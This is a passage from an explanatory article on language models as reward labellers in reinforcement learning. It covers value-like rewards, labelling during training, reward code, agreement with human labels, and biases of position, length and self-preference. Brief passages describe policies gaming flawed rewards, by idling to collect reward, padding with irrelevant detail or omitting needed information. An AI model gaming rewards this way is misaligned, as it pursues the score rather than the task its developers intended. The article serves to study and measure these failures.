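A reward of this kind resembles a *value function*, which gives the total reward a policy can expect from a given state onwards. An agent holding the key has a higher value than one still looking for it, even if neither has earned any reward yet. With an expert's value function, a policy could often choose well by looking only one step ahead.

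To test the resemblance, the researchers measured how strongly the labeller's rewards correlated with the value functions of policies at several stages of training. In three settings, the correlation grew as the policies improved and was higher than that for the environment's own reward. For Wordle, they wrote a nearly optimal policy in code and estimated its value function, which correlated almost perfectly with the labeller's rewards.

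The match depends on the information the labeller has about the task. When the researchers changed the meaning of Wordle's colours, the correlation became very low, but adding hints about the new rules to the prompt restored it.

Using something like a value function as the reward can also encourage the agent to wait, because a promising state stays promising while the agent does nothing. If holding the key earns 0.6 at every step, an agent that stands still for 100 steps collects 60, more than it would get by going straight to the goal and ending the episode. Motif's discount for repeated messages removes most of the gain from waiting, but it requires counting how often the agent has seen something. This is easy with fixed messages but hard with camera images, which are rarely identical.

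In another NetHack experiment, Klissarov and colleagues replaced the count with an instruction. They showed the labeller pairs of short sequences instead of single messages and told it to avoid repetitive sequences. This worked about as well as counting, as long as the reward model also received a sequence and the labeller kept judging new behaviour during training. When they collected all the preferences beforehand, performance collapsed, probably because the policy changed so often.

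Motif also trained its reward model on a fixed set of preferences, and the model worked. One possible reason is that a better NetHack policy still produces many of the same messages, such as "The door opens." There are far more possible sequences of messages than single messages, so a new policy soon produces sequences that were not in the reward model's training data. A reward model may therefore become outdated faster when it scores longer stretches of behaviour.

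### Labelling during training

Zheng and colleagues built a system that labels new behaviour while the policy trains. As the agent plays, a program queues any message that has no label. The labeller takes the newest message first, so its answers tend to concern the policy's current behaviour. The policy trains on whatever labels are available, so training ran at 80% to 95% of its normal speed.

They tried three ways of using the labeller's answers. The simplest stores a yes-or-no label for whether each message is helpful for making progress, and gives a reward of 1 whenever a message labelled helpful appears again. Messages without a label earn 0. The second trains a small model on these labels so that it can also judge new messages. The third trains a reward model on preferences, as Motif does.

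The model trained on yes-or-no labels matched Motif on every task except the Oracle task, where it still performed well. It didn't need Motif's collection of earlier games, which took an extra billion steps of play to gather. Preferences can rank finding hundreds of gold pieces above finding two, while the yes-or-no reward treats both the same, but using preferences brought no significant improvement. The stored labels alone did nearly as well as the trained model.

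The researchers think the simple methods did well because their agents saw only the beginning of NetHack, where a few messages keep recurring. In a setting with more varied text, stored labels would cover less of the behaviour, and the trained model should have a larger advantage. They found some evidence for this when they kept only 1% of the labels, since performance with stored labels dropped sharply while the trained model did about as well as before. Using four GPUs for the labeller instead of one produced many more labels but no significant improvement, so many of the extra labels were probably redundant.

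*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of methods that divide long tasks into shorter ones, calls the performance of these simpler methods surprisingly strong. It asks whether developers can get the benefits that preferences bring to exploration and credit assignment without the added complexity. In NetHack's early levels, it seems they can. This is consistent with the poor result for direct scores in the 2024 comparison, because giving a recurring message a yes-or-no label is easier than scoring every observation consistently.

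### When reward code does better

Reward code can match or slightly exceed preferences if the language model gets enough information about the environment. Klissarov and colleagues tested this on Meta-World:

| Source of the reward | Extra information | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences from PaliGemma | None | 72% ± 8 |
| Code from GPT-4o, using images | None | 0% ± 1 |
| Code from GPT-4o, using images | An expert's demonstration | 79% ± 7 |
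| Code from GPT-4o, using the robot's internal measurements | None | 5% ± 3 |
| Code from GPT-4o, using the robot's internal measurements | Background knowledge about useful functions | 76% ± 6 |

The two best results for code are slightly higher than the result for preferences, but the margins of error overlap. GPT-4o is also much more capable than PaliGemma. With Llama 3 70B instead of GPT-4o, code based on the robot's measurements reached only 10%, even with the background knowledge. The extra information may be easy to get in a simulator with good documentation, but it may not be available outside one.

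More recent work has reduced the input that the code-writing model needs. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes LEARN-Opt, which works from a text description of the system and the goal. Unlike Eureka, it doesn't need the environment's source code or a human-defined measure of success. Language models also write the measures it uses to rank candidate rewards. The paper reports that LEARN-Opt performed as well as Eureka or better, and that cheaper language models could find rewards as good as those from larger ones.

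A developer can also use both kinds of reward. In *CoRe* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini writes reward code and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that accepts images, supplies preferences. The preferences can cover qualities visible only in the images.

When a language model writes the reward as code, much of the computation moves from labelling to training. Cardenoso and Caarls found that the average candidate reward failed, so a developer has to run the process several times and train a policy on each candidate to find a good one. If one run in five produces a good reward, ten runs give an 89% chance of at least one. LEARN-Opt then ranks the candidates using measures based on the same description as the rewards. If the language models misinterpret that description, they may write a reward for the wrong behaviour and a measure that ranks it first.

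## Agreement between the model's labels and human labels

If a language model misreads the task description, it may repeat the mistake in any check it writes from that description. Human labels don't depend on the model's reading, so developers compare a sample of the model's labels with them before training. The result is easy to misinterpret because people make mistakes too, and labels that match human ones more closely don't always train a better policy.

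### Training on each kind of label

Lee and colleagues compared the two sources directly in 2023 and 2024, using PaLM 2 models. They trained one reward model on human preferences and another on PaLM 2 Large's preferences, then used each to train a copy of the same small model. People ranked the responses of the two policies and of the baseline, which had not gone through reinforcement learning:

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected for length | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, corrected for length |
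|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-feedback policy preferred to the baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human-feedback policy preferred to the baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI-feedback policy preferred to the human-feedback policy | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The policies trained with AI feedback and human feedback wrote longer summaries than the baseline, averaging 164 and 161 characters respectively, compared with 132. Length can sway people's judgement of quality, so Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, and used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. This adjustment removed more than half of each policy's advantage over the baseline.

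Before the correction, none of the differences between the two policies was statistically significant. A real gap of a few points could still exist, because the results also varied between experiments. After the correction, the human-feedback policy beat the baseline 67% of the time in a separate experiment, instead of 61%.

Harmlessness was the only task with a clear difference. People rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses as harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the baseline. However, the labeller's prompt for this task included two worked examples, so the result isn't zero-shot.

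A language model also helped select the human-feedback policy. Lee and colleagues shortlisted four versions of each policy from different points in training. To choose the final one, they had a language model estimate how often each version would beat the baseline, and they inspected about a dozen examples themselves. This may have made the two policies more alike than their labels were.

When the researchers read the summaries, they noticed that the human-feedback policy sometimes invented plausible facts, such as the age of a post's author, where the AI-feedback policy did not. The AI-feedback policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. But when people ranked 70 examples without knowing which policy had written them, the differences in accuracy, coverage and coherence were not significant.

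### Is 78% a good score?

On pairs of summaries, PaLM 2 Large's choices matched the human labels 78.0% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the small version and 62.7% for the extra-small version. Lee and colleagues considered 78% a good result because people had agreed with each other on 73% to 77% of such pairs.

The human figures come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the OpenAI project that collected the preferences. Hired labellers chose the same summary as the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Both figures cover pairs of summaries from a single 1.3-billion-parameter model. The researchers excluded pairs where someone had no preference but kept those where someone had a slight one.

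Lee and colleagues tested PaLM 2 on easier pairs. They kept only those that the OpenAI labellers had scored 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale of confidence that one summary was better. The OpenAI researchers used a similar filter when they selected reward models. For each labeller, they set a confidence cut-off above which they expected the labels to match the researchers' own 80% of the time. 80% is therefore a fairer human figure for the filtered pairs, and PaLM 2 Large falls slightly short of it, so the original comparison makes the model look better relative to humans than it should.

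The 80% figure is only a rough standard, because human agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The 78.0% is the best result from 11 prompts that Lee and colleagues tried on the same pairs, so part of its lead over the others may be luck.

Agreement between people can also increase. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, and researchers who discussed the comparisons agreed about 95% of the time. Some of the original disagreement therefore probably came from oversights or different readings of the instructions rather than lasting differences in taste. However, people may also give in to a colleague during a discussion.

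### Allowing for mistakes in the human labels

When the labeller and a person disagree, the person may be the one who is wrong. Suppose each pair has one correct answer, every person is right with the same probability p, and people's mistakes are independent. Two people agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement between people = p² + (1 − p)².

If they agree 75% of the time, p is about 0.85. Now let q be the probability that the labeller is right. Its agreement with one person is

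agreement with a person = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p).

This equals 78% when q is about 0.90. On these assumptions, the labeller is right more often than the people who check it, and even a perfect labeller would match a person only 85% of the time.

The labeller is slightly worse than a person if people instead agree on 80% of the pairs, which is the fairer figure for the filtered data. Each person is then right about 89% of the time and the labeller about 86%.

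The calculation breaks down when people and the labeller share a bias. Suppose that on 10% of pairs, a long summary full of irrelevant detail fools everyone, including the labeller. They all agree on these pairs, and they are all wrong. If mistakes on the remaining 90% are independent, the same agreement figures of 75% and 78% now mean that a person is right only 75% of the time and the labeller just under 80%:

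| Agreement between people | Mistakes | A person is right | The labeller is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Independent | 85% | 90% |
| 80% | Independent | 89% | 86% |
| 75% | Everyone wrong together on 10% of pairs | 75% | 80% |

A developer who sees only the agreement figures could not distinguish the first row from the third. The policies trained on the two sets of labels would behave differently, because a policy trained on the third row's labels could earn reward by adding irrelevant detail.

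*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides evidence that the mistakes of language models and people are not independent, because both have trouble with many of the same texts. The researchers sorted texts by whether several language models gave them the same label. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models largely agreed, but 60% of the time where the models disagreed. Agreement among the researchers' own human coders was also lower on the texts where the models disagreed.

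Shared difficulty alone adds little error to the calculation. If half the texts were easy and half difficult, and mistakes were independent within each half, an expert would be right about 84% of the time, while the formula gives 86% from the overall agreement of 76.5%. The error becomes large only if people and models also make the same wrong choice on the difficult texts. A developer can't tell whether they do from a drop in agreement, and needs pairs with known correct answers to check.

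### Agreement and the quality of the policy

Developers measure agreement partly because they hope it predicts how well the trained policy will do. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, it was a poor guide to which source of labels to use. The table shows how often each reward model matched human preferences that it had not seen in training:

| Task | Reward model trained on human labels | Reward model trained on AI labels | Better policy |
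|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | No clear difference |
| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% | No clear difference |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% | AI labels |

The reward models trained on human labels had an advantage in this test, because the test preferences came from the same datasets as their training labels. A reward model can score well by learning the habits of a particular group of labellers, including their mistakes. The people who later judged the policies may not have shared those habits.

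Random mistakes in the labels also do less harm than one might expect from the agreement figures. If a labeller is right 75% of the time and its mistakes follow no pattern, the best fit under the Bradley-Terry formula is a reward gap of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, in the correct direction. With enough pairs, the reward model learns the right ranking even though a quarter of the labels are wrong.

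The reward model trained on labels from PaLM 2 XS, the extra-small labeller, may have been more accurate than the labels themselves. The labels matched human ones 62.7% of the time, and the reward model was right on 66.4% of unseen preferences, but these figures come from different test sets and are not strictly comparable. After correcting for length, the resulting policy beat the baseline 59% of the time, the same as the policy trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels, although those labels' agreement with human ones was 15 points higher.

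Lee and colleagues compared a short prompt with a detailed one. The prompt whose labels agreed more often with human labels led to the better policy, but the other prompt led to the more accurate reward model.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested the link between accuracy and usefulness with many more reward models. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In most areas the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. This is harder than choosing between two responses. A reward model with an independent 90% chance of ranking the correct response above each wrong one would rank it first only 73% of the time (0.9³).

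The first experiment used 113 reward models to select responses, without any training. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and each reward model chose the one it scored highest. Across several standard tests, the quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores, so a reward model that did well on the benchmark was usually good at picking from a fixed set of answers.

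The result was different in reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. The reward models that scored lowest on the benchmark produced worse policies, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. They had started from a different model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts.

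A likely reason is that reward models become stale as the policy changes. Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores every response between 0.50 and 0.51 can rank them perfectly and still give the policy very little to learn from. Malik and colleagues cite earlier research which found that both accuracy and the spread of scores across a policy's responses affect training.

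*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found an even weaker link for the first version of RewardBench. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores tended to produce worse results after reinforcement learning. One possible cause is that developers had tuned their models to the benchmark. Developers can use such scores to rule out very poor reward models, but not to choose among good ones.

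### Imitating the labeller instead

A policy can also improve for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the preferences. Developers usually start with supervised training, in which the policy imitates example responses called demonstrations. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) argued that many reported gains from AI feedback arose because a weaker model wrote the demonstrations than provided the preferences. In the popular datasets of the time, GPT-3.5 had written the demonstrations and GPT-4 provided the preferences, so the preferences could make up for the weak demonstrations.

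Sharma and colleagues compared training methods on several open models, using the same prompts. In the usual method, a model first imitated GPT-3.5 on 10% of the prompts and then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%. This often raised its win rate against an older OpenAI model by more than 10 percentage points compared with imitating GPT-3.5 on every prompt. But models that imitated GPT-4 on every prompt did as well or better. When GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations for the first stage, learning from its preferences brought little or no gain. Using Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4 gave similar results.

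A preference can only rank the responses it compares. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated problem with 100 possible actions. The teacher's actions were typically better than about 80% of the alternatives, and the student's were better than about 40%. The student improved by learning from preferences between its own actions, but it rarely tried an action as good as the teacher's. Copying the teacher worked better, even though the teacher was also imperfect.

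No people judged these policies, which leaves a gap in the evidence. The same model, GPT-4 or Claude, provided the preferences and judged the final responses. Such a model may rate text that resembles its own more highly, which would help the policies that imitated it. The researchers point out that the set-up should also have helped the policies trained on preferences, because their training and testing used the same model and prompt.

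The argument could apply to Lee and colleagues' summaries. Their baseline was trained on summaries written by Reddit users, and people preferred the AI-feedback policy's summaries to those 79% of the time. The demonstrations were therefore weak, and PaLM 2 Large might have written much better ones. Lee and colleagues didn't train a policy to imitate PaLM 2 Large's summaries, so we don't know how much of the gain depended on reinforcement learning.

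It can't explain all of their results, though. In the direct-reward experiment on helpfulness, the policy improved even though the labeller was the same model the policy started from, not a stronger one.

Sharma and colleagues also warned against applying their conclusion to human feedback. People find it much easier to compare two long answers than to write a good one, while having a language model write an answer costs about as much as having it compare two. Imitation also requires a model that can do the task, and a language model might recognise a good backflip from a description of a robot's movements without being able to control the robot's joints.

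### Questions with a correct answer

Human preferences are a poor standard for checking a model's labels on difficult technical questions. Someone with a few minutes to compare two mathematical proofs may choose the longer or more confidently written one. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2024) therefore tests labellers on 350 pairs in which one response is correct and the other is wrong. The pairs come from hard questions that GPT-4o answered several times, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. Because the same model wrote both responses in a pair, the labeller cannot rely on differences in style.

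Each labeller compared every pair in both orders, and contradictory choices counted as wrong. The table gives the share of pairs that three labellers got right:

| Labeller | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 80.9% |

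Tan and colleagues are too harsh in describing GPT-4o's result as only slightly better than random guessing. A labeller that flipped a coin each time would be right in both orders for only 25% of pairs. The 50% baseline applies to a labeller that picks a response at random and keeps that choice when the order changes. The pairs were also especially hard for GPT-4o because they contained its own mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as a labeller fell from 64.3% to 44.8% when the pairs were written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o.

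In the experiments where one model serves as both labeller and starting policy, the labeller has to recognise mistakes that it is prone to make itself. Tan and colleagues found that models were about as good at judging the answers as at solving the problems. GPT-4o judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly and solved 54.6% of the problems. It was better at judging than solving in mathematics (75.0% against 58.9%) but worse in coding (59.5% against 73.8%), where running the program would be a more reliable check.

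Newer models do much better. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports two JudgeBench scores for each labeller, and those for seven recent open models, including Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, range from 66.9% to 93.5%. The scores probably cover only the knowledge category, because every percentage corresponds to a whole number of that category's 154 pairs. GPT-4o scored 50.7% in that category and o3-mini 67.5%. The two papers may also use different scoring rules, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large improvement.

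RewardBench 2 shows that a labeller's accuracy can vary widely even among questions with clear answers. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct response in 89.8% of the mathematics cases but only 61.9% of the cases with precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u", which a short program can check without error. The best reward model in the results reached 66.3% on the precise-instruction cases.

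### Questions of taste

The same recent models are much less accurate at predicting preferences on Arena-Expert, a collection of people's votes between responses to expert-level prompts. The scores in *JudgeProfile* range from 59.0% to 66.4%. Kimi-K3 scored 59.0% and 62.4%, although one of its two scores on JudgeBench was 93.5%. Models have evidently improved less at predicting what people like than at judging questions with correct answers.

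Part of the gap comes from errors in the human votes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that trained labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time on responses to ordinary instructions. If voters on Arena-Expert agreed equally often and their mistakes were independent, a perfect labeller would match a single vote about 84% of the time. If the voters agreed only 60% of the time, a perfect labeller would match about 72% of votes, so a score of 66% would be close to the limit.

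When people disagree because their tastes differ, it makes little sense to call one side mistaken. Suppose 70% of people prefer a concise answer and 30% prefer a detailed one. Two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a labeller that always picks the concise answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time. The labeller's agreement is higher because it always picks the majority's preference, not because it has better judgement. A policy trained on its choices would give everyone concise answers, including the 30% who prefer detailed ones.

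High agreement among several labellers is also weak evidence that they are right. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in many languages, three language models and three people scored the same 300 items on a five-point scale. The models' scores were within one point of each other 92% of the time, compared with 79% for the people. Language models often learn from similar data, so they may share preferences and mistakes. The models' average scores correlated at 0.78 with the people's average scores, which is better evidence of quality than the models' agreement with one another.

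### Expert judgement

Studies from 2026 often compare labellers with experts using a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. If 90% of responses are harmless, a labeller that always answers "harmless" agrees with an accurate expert 90% of the time without reading anything. Kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement depends on how often each side uses each label. The careless labeller gets 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

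In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people checked whether chatbot responses broke particular rules in a rubric. The labeller agreed with them 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, which implies chance agreement of about 54%. The people agreed with each other about as well. The questions were narrow and needed only a yes or no, which probably made them easier for both the labeller and the people.

More detailed labels can be far less reliable. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. Two expert annotators agreed on 77.5% of the labels overall. On most questions, the labeller, Llama 3.3 70B, matched them in 84% to 96% of the cases where they agreed with each other. But on a four-way label for what happened to the chatbot's original claim, it matched them in only 44.9% of such cases. Merging the four options into two, whether the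 chatbot kept or dropped its claim, raised the figure to 85.2%.

On the four-way label, the kappa between the labeller and a person was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.54 between the two people. Comparing only these values would have hidden that the labeller often used the four options differently from both people in cases where they agreed with each other. A developer training a policy on these labels would do better to reward the simpler distinction.

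Language models can sometimes label well even when the task requires specialist knowledge. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used them to judge proposed scientific laws on memorisation, validity and structure. Kappa between the models and the combined labels of five experts was 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84, within the range for pairs of experts on every measure. Combined labels are easier to match because combining removes some of the experts' individual mistakes, but the models also agreed well with each expert separately, with kappas from 0.66 to 0.88.

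Agreement also depends on whether the labeller judges a finished result or the work that led to it. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), AI agents tried to explain how parts of a neural network work. Kappa between labellers and people was 0.75 and 0.86 for two measures of the final output, but 0.48 for whether the agent's plan to test its explanation was sound. People also agreed less with each other about the plans. A reward for good intermediate steps would therefore rely on less reliable labels than a reward for the final explanation.

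Agreement varies more in medical studies. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that reported agreement with experts and found rates from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. One labeller matched at least one expert 83% of the time but matched the majority only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is a very lenient standard, because if three experts split two to one on a yes-or-no question, either answer meets it.

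The choice of people for the comparison can matter as much as the choice of standard. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained experts rated chatbots' emotional support on three qualities, called Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. Their agreement with each other ranged from 0.80 for Soothe to 0.40 for Endorse. Two language models had kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the experts' average ratings, which the researchers warn are an easier target than a single expert's. The average ratings of people without clinical training had kappas of only 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41 with the same target. A developer who checked the labeller only against ordinary users could therefore count some labels as errors even though the experts would agree with them.

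## Systematic errors in the labels and how to test for them

Two labellers can both be right on 80% of pairs and still train very different policies. Suppose a developer wants a polite negotiator and collects only pairs in which one message is clearly more polite. If a labeller makes its mistakes at random, the fitted reward gap between the messages shrinks to about 1.4, but the politer message still gets the higher reward.

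Suppose two labellers each pick the wrong message as more polite in 20% of pairs, the first at random and the second whenever the ruder message is much longer than the polite one. If the reward model can detect length, it learns from the second labeller to score long, rude messages above short, polite ones. Collecting more labels helps only with the first labeller's errors. With ten of its labels on similar pairs, the wrong message wins a majority less than 1% of the time, and that chance keeps falling as labels accumulate.

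Repeating the question doesn't reveal this kind of error either. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as labellers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, gave nearly the same verdicts each time it judged the same pairs, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest position bias of the 21. To find a systematic error, a developer has to change only one feature of a pair and check whether the label changes.

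### Position

Lee and colleagues tested three PaLM 2 models for position bias by swapping the order of the two summaries in each pair. The largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, the middle one in 21% and the smallest in 56%. In those pairs, the largest model chose the first summary 94% of the time, while the two smaller models chose the second 91% and 99% of the time. Correcting all three models for a bias towards the first summary would therefore have adjusted the smaller two in the wrong direction.

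A labeller can also contradict itself because it is unsure, without favouring either position. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to distinguish the two causes. If a labeller prefers one response and picks it with probability p in either order, its answers to the two orders contradict each other with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If it ignores the content and picks the first position with probability q, that probability is q² + (1 − q)², which is at least 50%.

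Awuni and colleagues applied this to four older families of open models. Gemma 2 contradicted itself on 78.8% of pairs, the rate expected from a labeller that ignored the content and picked the first response about 88% of the time. Yi 1.5, at 53.4%, was also over the limit, as was the smallest PaLM 2 model. Llama 3.1 (47.3%) and Qwen 2.5 (42.1%) were under it, so their rates alone can't show whether they were biased or undecided. In such cases, the developer can check which position the model picks in the contradictory pairs, since an undecided labeller should pick each about equally often.

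Newer models often show less position bias, but not always. Norman and colleagues measured how far the share of wins for one position was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 9.4 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. For the median labeller, swapping the order of the responses changed the verdict on 9% of ordinary chatbot questions and 17% of the harder questions in JudgeBench. The researchers used one prompt and switched off built-in reasoning in models that have it, so the same models may behave differently when they reason first.

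The bias also varies with the task. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions in Yagubyan's experiment. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model favoured the second position in 273 of the 300 cases where it clearly followed position. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second position in 794 of 795 such cases, although its bias on Norman and colleagues' chatbot questions was only 4.1 points. Developers therefore can't rely on a published figure for a model in place of a test on their own task.

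An average can also hide position bias. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first response on 17 of 29 questions, which is close to even. But when Yagubyan analysed each question separately, position had a significant effect on 24 of them. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position matters most when the two responses are close in quality, so a test that uses only pairs with a clear quality difference will underestimate the bias.

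When a developer asks the model to compare each pair in both orders, the pairs that get contradictory answers yield little or no preference. For Gemma 2, that would be nearly four out of five pairs, and the remaining labels come mostly from easy pairs.

The developer can instead ask once per pair and randomise the order, which takes less compute. If a labeller follows position on 20% of pairs and judges the rest correctly, about half of those 20% will be wrong by chance, leaving about 10% random errors that the reward model can average out. This fails if the order depends on where the responses came from. If the developer always puts the old policy's response first and the new policy's second, a labeller that prefers the second position will make the new policy look better than it is.

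### Length

Norman and colleagues also measured the correlation between each labeller's choices and the difference in length between the two responses. It was below 0.011 for all 21 labellers. They describe this as far smaller than the effects that studies reported in 2023, but warn that other prompts and tasks could give different results.

These values are almost suspiciously low, because longer answers often cover more of the question and even an unbiased labeller might show some correlation. A value near zero could mean that length has no influence, or that the labeller rewards detail and penalises padding, and the two effects cancel out.

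Other evidence suggests that labellers are very sensitive to length when asked to judge verbosity. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), language models and people rated how verbose other models' responses were. The language models' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with the raw length of the responses, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. These ratings were of verbosity rather than quality, but if a task description asks for "concise" replies, the labeller may penalise length itself where a person would object only to padding. A policy could then earn reward by leaving out necessary information.

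A matched-pair test separates length from quality. The developer takes 200 replies and writes a longer version of each that only restates the same points. Someone checks that the meaning hasn't changed. The labeller then compares each pair in both orders, and the developer counts how often it picks the longer version. With 200 pairs, chance moves the result by about 7 percentage points either side of 50%, so a win rate of 60% for the longer versions would be good evidence of a bias towards length.

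The test needs a second set of pairs in which the longer version adds a useful fact. A labeller that always picks the shorter reply would do perfectly on the first set and fail on the second.

The result can also help to correct the reward. If a reply padded to twice its length beats the original 60% of the time, the padding adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to its score on the Bradley-Terry scale. The developer could subtract 0.41 from the reward for each doubling of length. This correction assumes that padding has the same effect everywhere. It will penalise a reply that has to be long, and it may be wrong for lengths outside the tested range.

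### Full rewrites and small edits

Developers may guess the direction of a bias incorrectly. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) used three language models to choose between corrections of ungrammatical sentences. Some corrections fixed only the errors, while others rewrote the sentence to sound more natural. Language models tend to produce such rewrites, so a developer might expect them to choose rewrites too often.

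To check whether the language models favoured rewrites too much, four people compared 100 of the pairs. Some pairs contained a rewrite and a smaller edit. Among those on which at least three of the four people agreed, people chose the rewrite 83.3% of the time and the language models chose it 66.7% of the time. If anything, the language models chose rewrites too rarely, so penalising rewrites in advance would have moved the labels further from people's choices.

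The evidence is very thin, though. The language models chose the rewrite in eight cases, and if eight is 66.7%, there were only 12 pairs, and people would have chosen the rewrite in ten. People agreed with seven of the models' eight choices of the rewrite, so they disagreed with the models on four pairs, favouring the rewrite in three and the original in one. Four tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 62.5% of the time.

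The prompt may also have affected the result, because it instructed the labellers to treat minimal edits and rewrites as equally valid and not to use the amount of editing as a criterion. In the final training data, rewrites won 601 of their 1,161 direct comparisons with minimal edits, or 52%. This is consistent with the labellers having no strong preference for either style, but it doesn't show whether their individual choices were correct.

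### Preference for related models

A labeller may favour responses from its own model family because it is biased or because those responses are better. Awuni and colleagues show that inferring bias from this preference alone can be misleading. They had models from four families judge responses from all four, without letting any model judge its own text. The Qwen labeller gave Qwen responses 16 percentage points more support than it gave the others. The Yi labeller showed no such difference for Yi responses, so Qwen looked biased and Yi looked fair.

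The comparison changes when the responses stay the same and only the labeller changes. A score of 1 stands for a win and 0.5 for a tie or a contradictory pair:

| Family of the responses | Average score from the same family's labeller | Average score from the other three labellers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
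| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

Yi's labeller was as biased as Qwen's, but its preference only raised weak responses to an average score. Across all four families, the advantage was 6.7 percentage points, which is equivalent to a reward gap of about 0.27 on an evenly matched pair. Adding human judgements of quality to the analysis did not reduce the effect.

The labeller may prefer responses from its own model family partly because they are more familiar. It assigned each token of a same-family response about twice the probability it assigned a token of another family's response. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the family effect shrank by 61%. They caution that this doesn't prove familiarity causes the preference, since a third factor could make text both easier to predict and more highly rated.

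A labeller's preference for its own text is harder to establish. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every labeller ranked its own answer higher than outside labellers did. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect. Telling the labellers which model had written each answer reduced it by about 8%, although the researchers had expected an increase, so hiding the names is a poor remedy.

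*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten labellers and found that their apparent preference for their own responses disappeared after it controlled for other factors. In the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 rated its own responses 1.09 points higher than other models' responses and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher, but Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. These raw differences reflect the quality of the responses as well as any bias.

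*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test. On problems the labeller gets wrong, the test measures how often the labeller prefers its own wrong answer, then repeats the measurement with that answer replaced by a wrong one from another model of similar ability. A labeller that can't solve a problem will often choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it, so the test counts only the amount by which the first rate exceeds the second as self-preference.

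In reinforcement learning, the source of the responses matters as much as the size of the bias. If the policy writes both responses in a pair, a preference for the policy's model family raises both scores and largely cancels out, but it doesn't cancel if another model wrote one of them. Even when the policy writes both, the labeller may prefer the more predictable response, so familiarity could still influence training.

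Preference leakage occurs when the labeller also supplied some of the policy's training data. The policy has learned to write like the labeller, so the labeller may give it high scores partly because of the resemblance. Using a labeller from another model family reduces this risk, but labellers from different families can still make other mistakes in common.

### Confidence, flattery and missed errors

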